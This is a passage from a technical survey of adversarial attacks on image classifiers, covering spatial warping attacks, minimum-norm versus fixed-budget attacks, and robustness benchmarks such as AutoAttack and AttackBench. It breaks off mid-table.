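The comparison also favours stAdv. Xiao and colleagues limited the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner images to the same budget as the training examples, so the networks had been trained on changes of that size. The stAdv images had no limit on changes in pixel values, and as the quarter-pixel example shows, a tiny shift can change those values by several times such a budget.

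A more important limitation is that Xiao and colleagues made all these images against undefended networks and then tested them on the adversarially trained ones. The table therefore shows that spatial examples transfer to the adversarially trained networks better than pixel examples within the budget do, but not how well those networks would resist stAdv attacks aimed directly at them.

### Attacking the trained networks directly

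Laidlaw and colleagues ran that test by attacking each trained network with its own gradients, using a version of stAdv that limits the flow, and measuring how many images the network still classified correctly. Each cell below gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then under an L∞ attack, then under stAdv. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
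|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 89.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| On L∞ examples | 86.8%, 49.0%, 4.8% | 81.7%, 55.7%, 4.6% |
| On L2 examples | 85.0%, 39.5%, 7.8% | 75.3%, 46.1%, 22.8% |
| On stAdv examples | 86.2%, 0.1%, 53.9% | 77.1%, 2.6%, 65.3% |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4%, 30.2%, 46.4% | 72.6%, 45.0%, 51.3% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6%, 28.7%, 64.5% | 75.7%, 46.8%, 39.0% |

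Training on L∞ adversarial examples hardly helps against stAdv. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way classified 49% of images correctly under an L∞ attack but fewer than 5% under stAdv. The problem is therefore much worse than the transfer rates of 28% to 50% suggested. Training on stAdv examples gives just as little protection against the L∞ attack, under which accuracy was 0.1%.

The ImageNet-100 comparison is especially useful because Laidlaw and colleagues chose limits at which people noticed the attacks about equally often. Participants said the images differed in 11% of cases for the L∞ attack and 17% for stAdv. This small difference in visibility can't easily explain the fall in accuracy from 55.7% to 4.6%.

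The last two rows of the table come from Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images within a set LPIPS distance of the original, however they were changed. This distance can be computed from the classifier's own features or from those of a separate network, AlexNet. The method works against spatial attacks without training on any, probably because LPIPS gives similar distances to different kinds of barely visible change. Under L2 or L∞, a spatial change can be many times larger than an equally visible change in pixel values, so a training limit that covered both would have to be enormous.

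On CIFAR-10, perceptual training with AlexNet gave 64.5% accuracy under the stAdv attack, compared with 53.9% for training on stAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that perceptual training did better because its training examples were more varied. When they doubled the flow limit in stAdv training, accuracy under the attack with its original limit rose to 76.1%, the best result of all. That network still failed on almost every image under the L∞ attack.

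Aydin and colleagues got a different result on adversarially trained networks. Their version of stAdv fooled an FGSM-trained network on only 30% of images and a PGD-trained one on 27%, while the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 66% and 68%. They mention an L∞ budget of 8/255 for this test but don't say whether it applied to stAdv. If it did, it would have ruled out even a quarter-pixel shift of a sharp edge. They may also have kept the smoothness penalty too strong for networks that are harder to fool. A low success rate may only mean that the search missed adversarial images that exist, whereas each misclassified image in the tests of Laidlaw and colleagues is a real error.

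### Rotations and translations

A flow field can move every pixel separately. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, asked how much damage an attacker could do by just turning and shifting the whole picture. Their attack has three parameters, an angle θ and two shifts δu and δv. With the origin at the centre of the image, it moves the pixel at (u, v) to

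u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Bilinear interpolation again supplies the values between pixels, and black fills the empty corners.

This attack limits how far the image is rotated and shifted, not how much its pixel values change. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, but people will still recognise what is in the picture.

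Because there are only three parameters, an attacker can try a grid of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 versions of each image. They compared this grid with a gradient search of 200 steps and with "worst-of-10", which tries ten random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
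|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random combinations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of the gradient search did no better than a single random rotation and shift. Ten random rotations and shifts beat it on all three datasets, without requiring access to the network's weights.

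When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST also large flat areas. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak, so it often stops at a low one. The angles that fool a network also don't form one continuous range. A network may misclassify an image rotated by 10 degrees, classify it correctly at 14 and misclassify it again at 20. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that when an attack changes pixel values, searches from 100,000 random starts ended at similar losses.

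Yet stAdv also relies on gradients and almost always succeeds. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the peaks are such an obstacle because there are so few parameters to adjust. An attack with 2,048 adjustable displacements can usually find a small change that still raises the loss, while one with three parameters quickly runs out of directions to try.

Even the grid gives only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst rotation and shift. Its angles are 2 degrees apart, and on ImageNet its shifts are 12 pixels apart, so a finer grid would probably find more errors.

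Rotations reduce accuracy more than shifts do. On CIFAR-10, the grid search lowered it to 66.2% with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone and 2.8% with both. Cropped corners don't explain these drops, because accuracy still fell to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet when Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas so that nothing fell outside the frame.

Because the attack has a bound, it fails on some images, and its outputs include these failures unless the attacker discards them. A minimum-norm version is also possible. In 2015, Fawzi and Frossard measured the smallest transformation that fools a network. Engstrom and colleagues credit them with first showing that small rotations and shifts cause errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

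### Training against rotations

The obvious defence is data augmentation, which rotates and shifts the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with worst-of-10 training, in which they tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. In the table, the first figure is the accuracy on unaltered images and the second is the accuracy under the grid attack.

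| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3%, 26.0% | 92.6%, 2.8% | 76.0%, 31.4% |
| On L∞ examples | 98.7%, 1.2% | 80.2%, 6.0% | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.5%, 95.8% | 90.0%, 58.9% | 66.0%, 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 99.5%, 97.3% | 91.3%, 69.2% | 76.1%, 52.8% |

On MNIST, random augmentation nearly solved the problem. On ImageNet, it lowered ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points and barely improved accuracy under attack. Worst-of-10 training on ImageNet raised accuracy under attack by over 21 points without lowering ordinary accuracy.

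L∞ training again gives little or no protection, and on MNIST it made the network far more vulnerable. Engstrom and colleagues also added an L∞ perturbation to the rotated and shifted image. The combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone, which suggests that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. Laidlaw and colleagues thought much the same of stAdv, because the images vulnerable to it overlapped only partly with those vulnerable to an L2 attack.

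Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no retraining, in which the network classifies several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input and returns the most common label. Together with worst-of-10 training, this voting raised accuracy under the grid attack to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. On the ordinary MNIST network, voting alone lowered accuracy under the same attack from 26.0% to 18.8%, so it isn't a reliable substitute for training.

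### Later ways of warping an image

Later attacks change how the flow field is computed, which parts of the image it moves and how it is kept small. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) builds the distortion from many small deformations. It finds each one with a gradient descent step, applies it and continues from the deformed image, whereas stAdv optimises one flow field for the original image.

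Aydin and colleagues split the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and warp only the colour channels, because people notice errors in brightness more easily than errors in colour. Outlines stay where they were, and the attack needs no smoothness penalty. In a stricter version, each displacement is the tanh of a free variable, which keeps it below one pixel, much as Carlini and Wagner used tanh to keep pixel values in range.

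Without that limit, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of images, slightly more than stAdv. The limit reduced this to 88.8%. These figures exclude 1,467 of the 10,000 test images because their colours were too weak to work with. In the untimed human study, participants judged the colour-shifted images to be unchanged 77.53% of the time, compared with 50.51% for stAdv.

Because the attack leaves the brightness channel unchanged, a defender can remove its changes by converting every image to grey. But the network then loses colour information too, and its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 93.7% to 86.3%.

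Liu and colleagues limit the warp to the most prominent object in the picture, which a separate network marks. The attack starts with a small region and enlarges it if it hasn't succeeded after a set number of steps. Instead of the smoothness penalty, it uses a small cap on the displacements and adjusts that cap as it runs. Unlike the penalty, the cap also restricts a uniform shift, but it lets neighbouring pixels move in different directions. The attack succeeded on at least 99.86% of images against each of five ImageNet networks, and participants judged 88.98% of the warped images to be unmodified.

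All these flow-field attacks need the network's gradients. *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement. It blurs the image to separate coarse structure from fine detail and warps only the detail. To estimate a gradient, it draws a batch of random flow fields, applies each one and observes how the network's scores change. The cap on the displacements starts at 0.1 and rises in equal steps until the allowed number of queries runs out.

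The paper claims nearly 100% success on ordinary networks within 1,000 queries, and success in most cases on adversarially trained networks within 10,000. If the image can be visibly tilted, an attacker can succeed with far fewer queries. Ten random rotations and shifts reduced the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 20%.

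## Why these attacks return misclassified images and bounded attacks may not

An attack that may rotate an image by at most 30 degrees leaves some images correctly classified, and so does PGD with a small budget. Carlini-Wagner and DDN usually leave none, for four reasons:

1. Misclassification is a condition of the problem they solve, so a tiny perturbation that leaves the label correct isn't a solution at all.
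2. The distance can grow until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack raises its penalty weight after a failed round, and DDN lengthens its perturbation while the label is still correct.
3. A misclassified image always exists at some distance. If the original shows a dog, any image that the network labels "cat" meets the condition, even an actual photograph of a cat. The only exception is a classifier that gives every possible image the same label.
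4. Both attacks return the closest misclassified image they have come across, even if the search has since moved back across the decision boundary.

PGD raises the loss as far as it can within a perturbation budget and returns its final image, whether or not the label has changed. The nearest misclassified image may lie outside that budget.

This proves only that a misclassified image exists, not that a search will find one. An attack that starts from an image of another class, as FMN can, avoids this problem because it has a misclassified image before its first step.

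### What a warp can reach

Only part of this argument applies to stAdv. Its objective includes the Carlini-Wagner logit loss, and the attack sets no limit on how far pixel values may change. But a warp can only rearrange and blend values already in the picture, so it may be unable to produce a misclassified image. For example, no warp can change a blank picture.

This restriction is weak for an MNIST digit, which contains both black and white. Each pixel can take its value from any point of the original, and interpolating between a black point and a white one gives every shade of grey, so some flow field turns a 3 into almost any 8. Colour photographs are more restricted because each pixel takes all three of its colour values from the same point, so no flow field can put a red bus into a photograph that contains no red.

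The smoothness penalty is a bigger obstacle. To turn a 3 into an 8, neighbouring pixels may have to take their values from distant points, which makes the penalty very large. If the penalty outweighs the gain in the logit loss, the search ends with an image that is still classified correctly. The attack failed in rare cases in the main tests by Xiao and colleagues, which used a single penalty weight τ. Lowering τ after each failure would serve the same purpose as the Carlini-Wagner search over c.

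### PGD on the two-pixel image

In the two-pixel example, the boundary is 0.2 away and the gradient always points straight at it, so PGD with an L2 budget moves the image directly toward the boundary.

Suppose each step has length 0.04 and ε is 0.1. The third step would reach a distance of 0.12, so projection returns the image to (0.44, 0.42), and later steps end at the same point. The correct class still leads by 0.5. Running PGD for longer wouldn't help, because no image within 0.1 of the original has a smaller lead.

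With ε = 0.3, PGD crosses the boundary on its sixth step. The loss keeps rising on the other side, so PGD continues to (0.32, 0.26), where the wrong class leads by 0.5, while Carlini-Wagner and DDN stop at the boundary.

| Attack | Distance | Lead of the correct class | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| Carlini-Wagner (κ = 0) and DDN | 0.2 | about 0 | 0.50 |
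| Carlini-Wagner (κ = 1) | 0.4 | −1 | 0.73 |

An attack can therefore be almost certain to cause an error without making the classifier confident in the wrong label. PGD may not change the label at all, but when its perturbation budget extends well past the decision boundary, it produces a more confident error than DDN or the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0.

### Gradient-sign attacks with a search over the budget

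All of these attacks follow gradients, so the difference comes from the fixed budget. A fixed-budget attack behaves much like a minimum-norm attack once it can choose its own budget, as Carlini and Wagner's 2016 tests show. For each image, they ran FGSM with different values of ε and kept the smallest that produced the target label. They did the same with iterative gradient sign, a close relative of PGD, using steps of 1/256. They counted an image as a failure only if no value of ε worked.

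The table gives the success rate for a random target class, followed by the mean L∞ distance of the successful attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a search over ε | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |
| Iterative gradient sign with a search over ε | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞ version) | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |

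FGSM's results show that an attack can fail even with an unlimited budget. FGSM changes the image in one fixed direction, and ε only sets how far. If the network assigns no image along that path to the target class, the attack fails at every ε. For the hardest target, FGSM succeeded on at most 1% of images on any of the three datasets, while the iterative attack succeeded on 98% to 100%.

Cinà and colleagues used a similar search for every fixed-budget attack in their benchmark. For L2 attacks, the search starts at ε = 1 and halves ε after a success or doubles it after a failure. Once it has found both a budget that works and one that doesn't, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the closest two. It stops after ten runs in total. On the two-pixel image, PGD would succeed at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and fail at 0.125. The remaining six runs would narrow the smallest successful budget to 0.2012,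 close to the true distance of 0.2.

The search also works on real networks. With it, APGD (a version of PGD that sets its own step size) succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image under L2. Its optimality score was 92.9, the same as DDN's. A score of 100 would mean that the attack always matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark.

An unbounded attack can also be turned into a bounded one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, suggests counting every result beyond a stated distance as a failure.

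### The unbounded-attack check

Misclassified images always exist at some distance, so researchers can test whether an attack works by running it without a distance limit. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attack needs improvement if it doesn't reach 100% success under these conditions. They list this failure among four signs that a defence hides useful gradients without removing adversarial examples. The others are single-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and random sampling that finds errors where gradient methods find none.

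If we multiply the two-pixel classifier's lead by 1,000, the cross-entropy gradient at the original image rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation, so PGD started from there never moves. A test with ε = 0.3 would make the classifier look robust. The check detects the problem because PGD also fails with ε = 3. That bound includes every valid image, so the failure must come from the attack.

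*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applies the check to a published defence. AI-Guardian's developers had reported that attacks succeeded at most 30% of the time at an L∞ distortion of 2.0. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 permits every possible image. Even a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so the classifier would give them all the same label and be right for at most one class.

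Plots from AI-Guardian's developers also showed one attack's success on MNIST falling from 20% at a budget of 0.75 to under 10% at 1.0. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the attack must have missed misclassified images that were within its budget. A new attack, tailored to AI-Guardian, produced the attacker's chosen label for 92% of images with a budget of 0.25.

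In a sound evaluation, a bounded attack's success rises with its budget until accuracy reaches zero. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) reports this pattern for PGD against its adversarially trained networks.

An attack can pass the check on every image and still miss misclassified images that are much closer to the originals. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compared attacks on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. The median L2 distance was 3.24 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.15 for a new attack. On what appears to be the same network, Rony and colleagues reported 100% success for Carlini-Wagner at a median distance of 2.11, still nearly twice that of the new attack.

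### Searches that fail

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* reports that JSMA and SparseFool, two minimum-norm attacks that try to change few pixels, often failed to find misclassified images on defended networks.

DDN fails much less often. When Rony and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on the PGD-trained MNIST network, it failed on 0.4% of the images. The gradients must have kept pointing DDN in unhelpful directions, because the limit on distance can't explain these failures. Two MNIST images can be at most √784 = 28 apart, and a radius that starts at 1 and grows by 5% a step passes 28 after 69 steps.

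The Carlini-Wagner attack can also run out of rounds. With nine rounds and a starting value of 0.001, c can't rise above 100,000. The L0 and L∞ versions give up when c passes a limit such as 10¹⁰. In practice, short runs cause more trouble than these limits. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image, counting predictions and gradient calculations separately, so the Carlini-Wagner attack had far fewer than its original 90,000 steps. These are the success rates of its L2 version on CIFAR-10, at any distance, in five software libraries:

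| Library | Undefended | Adversarial training | Certified defence | Defence that obscures gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| AdvLib | 100% | 99.9% | 88.1% | 94.8% |
| CleverHans | 100% | 99.2% | 76.3% | 59.8% |
| TorchAttacks | 100% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 51.4% |
| ART | 99.5% | 61.2% | 71.5% | 36.9% |

The lowest figures overstate the attacks' success because they include images that the network misclassified before the attack. One implementation of APGD in the benchmark made a single prediction per image and calculated no gradients, so its scores of 5.2%, 7.6%, 61.0% and 34.5% on these four networks must be roughly their ordinary error rates. On the network that obscures gradients, ART's Carlini-Wagner attack therefore fooled only about 4% of the images that the network had classified correctly.

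DDN had the same query limit, and its Foolbox version succeeded on every image for all four networks. Adversarial examples therefore existed even for the images on which Carlini-Wagner failed.

### What the software returns

An attack can find a misclassified image and still return a correctly classified one. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last image instead of the best. In the 100-step DDN run on the two-pixel image, the best image was at distance 0.2001, but the last was at 0.197, where the correct class led by 0.017. Code that returned the last image would have reported a failure. The benchmark itself records the best image, so users who run the same software directly may get worse results than those in its tables.

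There is no standard output for a search that finds no misclassified image. The pseudocode by Rony and colleagues returns the closest misclassified image but doesn't specify what to return if there is none. When computing median distances, they count each failure as if the attack had returned a plain grey image. Carlini's code does return a plain grey image when it fails, so users need to check the classifier's label for the output.

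That check should use the rounded image. In the two-pixel example, rounding can change the lead by up to 0.014, which is enough to reverse a near-tie but not PGD's result with ε = 0.3. Rounding can also affect warped images, because interpolation rarely gives whole brightness levels.

### Misclassified by the attacked model

An image that fools one network may not fool another. For example, most of the stAdv images that Xiao and colleagues made against undefended networks failed against adversarially trained ones. Even with the same network, mildly filtering an image that lies just past the decision boundary can restore its correct label.

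Athalye and colleagues describe defences that randomly transform each input before classifying it, so the same image may get different labels on different runs. Suppose the two-pixel classifier adds random noise of up to 0.01 to each pixel, equally often up and down. The noise can move the lead by up to 0.07, so the classifier would misclassify DDN's best image only about half the time, but PGD's image at ε = 0.3 every time. Against such defences, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random transformations, which steers the attack towards an image that fools the classifier on most runs.

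A person may also agree with the network's new label. Rony and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that DDN altered until an adversarially trained network called it a 6, and it now looks like a 6. The attack changed the network's label, but the result isn't an adversarial example, because a person would no longer call it a 0. When an attack has no limit on distance, this becomes more likely as networks become harder to fool.

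## Measuring a defence by distance and by a fixed budget

Carlini-Wagner and DDN nearly always find a misclassified image at some distance, so their success rate doesn't distinguish a good defence from a useless one. Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on one undefended and two adversarially trained MNIST networks, and it succeeded on 100% of the images for all three. The median distance was 1.41 for the undefended network and 2.11 and 2.61 for the adversarially trained ones.

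Success rates are also a poor way to judge attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network that obscures its gradients, Cinà and colleagues found that one version of DeepFool fooled the network on every image. But its perturbations were so large that it scored 0.9 out of 100 for how close they came to the smallest known ones.

### From distances to a curve

A robustness curve gives the share of images that a network still classifies correctly at each budget ε. A minimum-norm attack supplies one distance d(x) per image, and the curve follows by counting:

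ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images)

An image that the network gets wrong without any attack has a distance of 0, so ρ(0) is the ordinary accuracy. Suppose an attack on two made-up networks finds these distances for the same five images:

| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

At ε = 0.5, four of A's five distances and two of B's five exceed the budget, so A's robust accuracy is 80% and B's is 40%. At ε = 1, A's falls to 0% and B's stays at 40%. The same ten distances determine the accuracy at any other budget.

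A PGD run at ε = 0.5 measures accuracy only at that budget, and every further point on the curve needs another run. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for shrinking robust networks, mentions avoiding these extra runs as an advantage of minimum-norm attacks. Alternatively, a tester can use a fixed-budget attack to search for the smallest ε that succeeds on each image, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) did.

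Defence A is more robust than defence B at a budget of 0.5 and less robust at 1, so their curves cross. Dong and colleagues saw this with two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The one trained with TRADES was more accurate than the PGD-trained one at an L∞ budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15.

The ranking of such a pair can depend on the summary figure used. A has the larger median distance (0.7 against 0.4), while B has the larger mean (0.72 against 0.6). The mean is also the area under the curve, because each image adds a strip of height one fifth and length d(x).

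### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

An attack can overestimate the smallest distance needed to fool a network but can't underestimate it, because it has found a misclassified image at the distance it reports. The measured accuracy curve therefore lies on or above the true one. If a better attack fools network A on image 2 at a distance of 0.45 instead of 0.6, A's measured accuracy at ε = 0.5 drops from 80% to 60%.

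Fixed-budget attacks also overestimate robustness, because an image counts as robust whenever the attack fails to find the adversarial examples within its budget. Dong and colleagues tested ADP, a defence that combines several networks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Under FGSM, it kept 56.0% accuracy, the same as a PGD-trained network. Under an iterative version of FGSM, ADP fell to 12.2%, while the PGD-trained network fell only to 48.3%.

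### Training on DDN examples

For adversarial training, Rony and colleagues ran 100 steps of DDN on each training image and trained the network on the result. They shortened any perturbation longer than 2.4 on MNIST or 1 on CIFAR-10 to that length. To save time on CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 passes through the ordinary images and then for 30 passes with DDN.

PGD training uses the highest-loss image it can find within the budget, whereas DDN training uses the closest misclassified image. In the two-pixel example, if both are capped at a distance of 0.3, PGD would train on an image 0.3 away and DDN on one at the boundary, 0.2 away. If both are capped at 0.1, they would train on the same image, which the classifier still gets right.

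Rony and colleagues wanted each training step to push the decision boundary away from the training image. They concede that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of PGD training, but point out that PGD only approximates the worst case in practice.

They compared their networks with undefended ones and with two public networks from Mądry and colleagues. The table gives accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST, then at 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The last row uses the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image.

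| Attack | Undefended | Mądry and colleagues | DDN-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.8%, 38.3% | 93.1%, 64.7% | 92.7%, 69.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.1%, 0.2% | 73.0%, 57.1% | 88.0%, 67.9% |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 45.2%, 0.1% | 69.9%, 56.9% | 87.6%, 68.0% |
| Closest of the three | 40.8%, 0.1% | 67.3%, 56.1% | 87.2%, 67.6% |

Testing with the Carlini-Wagner attack alone would have overstated the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by nearly six percentage points. DDN was stronger than Carlini-Wagner on that network but weaker on the undefended one, so neither attack could replace the other. Testing with DeepFool alone would have ranked the two defended MNIST networks in the wrong order.

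Even 67.3% is probably far too high. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* reports a median distance of 1.15, apparently for the same network. If so, the accuracy at 1.5 can't be above 50%.

The DDN-trained networks also did better at larger budgets. At a budget of 2.0 on MNIST, their accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 38.6% for Mądry and colleagues' network. At 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 39.9% and 24.4%. The DDN-trained networks were also more accurate than the PGD-trained ones on unperturbed images, with 99.0% against 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% against 87.3% on CIFAR-10.

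But the test used the L2 norm, and Mądry and colleagues had trained the CIFAR-10 network against L∞ changes of up to 8/255, according to Dong and colleagues. Mądry's team almost certainly trained the MNIST network against L∞ changes too, since their own experiments on both datasets used L∞ budgets. Only the DDN training had used the same kind of change as the test.

Scionis and colleagues later attacked two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's laboratory. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the network trained for L2 kept 70.4% accuracy and the one trained for L∞ kept 58.6%. That difference of almost 12 points is as large as the DDN-trained network's CIFAR-10 lead in the table, so the choice of training norm may explain the whole lead.

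### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most published robustness scores now use a fixed budget. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with one budget for each combination of norm and dataset. For CIFAR-10, the budgets are 0.5 under L2 and 8/255 under L∞.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn:

1. APGD with cross-entropy as its loss.
2. APGD with a loss based on a ratio of logit differences, much like the scaled lead in ALMA.
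3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which is a minimum-norm attack.
4. Square, which needs no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. One of them, the minimum-norm attack FAB, looks for the closest misclassified image at any distance, so its result counts only if that image lies within ε. AutoAttack then discards the distance and reports a single accuracy.

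AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and skips images on which an earlier one succeeded, so it needs fewer queries to test weak networks. Scionis and colleagues found that it averaged 195 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 network with no robustness under L2, and 7,566 on one that kept 77.1% accuracy.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues wanted to know how close each attack comes to the smallest possible perturbation. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks against five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection against four ImageNet networks. They allowed 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

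AttackBench enforces this limit without changing the attack's code. It wraps the network in a program that counts queries and saves the closest misclassified image. Once an attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but can't improve its result.

True minimum distances are unknown, so the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. These distances give a best curve, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. An attack's optimality on that network is

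(ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

where both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best distance on every image, and 0 if it fools the network on no further images within ε₀. The overall score is the average across networks.

Suppose the distances for network B above are the best known, and another attack finds 0, 0.3, 0.4, 1.5 and 2.5. Then ε₀ is 1.8 and ρ(0) · ε₀ is 1.44. The best area is 0.72, the attack's area is 0.80, and its score is 0.64/0.72, or 89%. This score is generous, because the attack's distances are too large on three of the four images it had to attack.

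The score also depends heavily on the hardest image. If image 5 had a best distance of 10 and the attack found nothing closer, the same errors on the other images would give a score of 99%. A small difference between two high scores can therefore correspond to a substantial difference in distance.

### What AttackBench found

DDN and APGD tied on CIFAR-10 under L2, but they did best on different networks. The table gives the L2 scores of several attacks. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the one in the third column of scores was trained with a method meant to resist unfamiliar attacks, and the one in the fourth with a method that uses extra data augmentation.

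| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial, unfamiliar attacks | Adversarial, augmentation | Obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| APGD (original code) | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| ALMA (AdvLib) | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 98.4 | 37.6 |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 95.6 | 1.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
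| Carlini-Wagner (CleverHans) | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 61.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner (TorchAttacks) | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 84.4 | 69.3 |

ALMA had the best or joint best score on two networks and did badly on two others. On the network with obscured gradients, FAB fooled the classifier on 98.2% of images but scored 1.2, while APGD scored 92.8. This illustrates why AutoAttack doesn't rely on FAB alone.

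The choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. On the third network, the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 44.8 in TorchAttacks and 95.2 in CleverHans, with a 100% success rate in both. The TorchAttacks version stopped after about 460 queries, while the CleverHans version used all 2,000. Both ran far shorter searches than the original attack did.

Other differences come from default settings. On ImageNet under L2, APGD scored 95.9 in AdvLib but 36.2 in its original code. AdvLib uses the logit-ratio loss by default, and the original uses cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 under L1, the ART library's version scored about 26 instead of 90.9, because it starts from five random points and runs out of queries before trying small budgets.

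Rounding also explains why AdvLib's two versions of DDN score differently. The version marked "NQ", presumably for "not quantised", averages 92.9 on CIFAR-10, like Foolbox's, and the other averages 88.5. With rounding, DDN would have fallen behind FMN, which scored 90.8 without rounding.

Some entries in the benchmark's tables don't fit its definition. The TorchAttacks version of APGD that calculated no gradients should have scored about 0 on the undefended network, but its listed score is 66.2. A single surprising figure for one library may therefore be a recording error.

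### Combining minimum-norm attacks

No single attack reached a score of 100, so Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combination. One of the seven minimum-norm attacks in their pool was new. It adapts APGD by adjusting the radius during the run, much as FMN does.

They tested 30 defended networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network. They used 17 of the networks to design the combinations and kept 13 for the final test. Every attack had one ordinary run and nine runs aimed at the most likely wrong classes, and most also had five runs from random starting points. Any misclassification counted as a success, even if a run missed its target class.

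A greedy procedure then divided a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among these runs. It started with no attacks, and at each step it compared the options for giving a run more queries, up to 1,000, and chose the one that raised the average optimality most per extra query. The larger combinations extend the smaller ones, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and continue later.

DDN was in the pool but wasn't chosen for any combination. For L2, the 12,000 queries went to ALMA, two versions of the new APGD attack, and above all PDGD, a method that adjusts the perturbation and a penalty weight together. This is consistent with DDN's first place in AttackBench, because the procedure favours attacks that do well on images where the others do badly, and DDN may have added little to the others. DDN also had no random restarts, whereas restarts took up a large share of PDGD's queries.

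Scionis and colleagues compared the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines. The table shows each method's average optimality and the number of networks on which the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the standard budget |
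|---|---|---|---|---|
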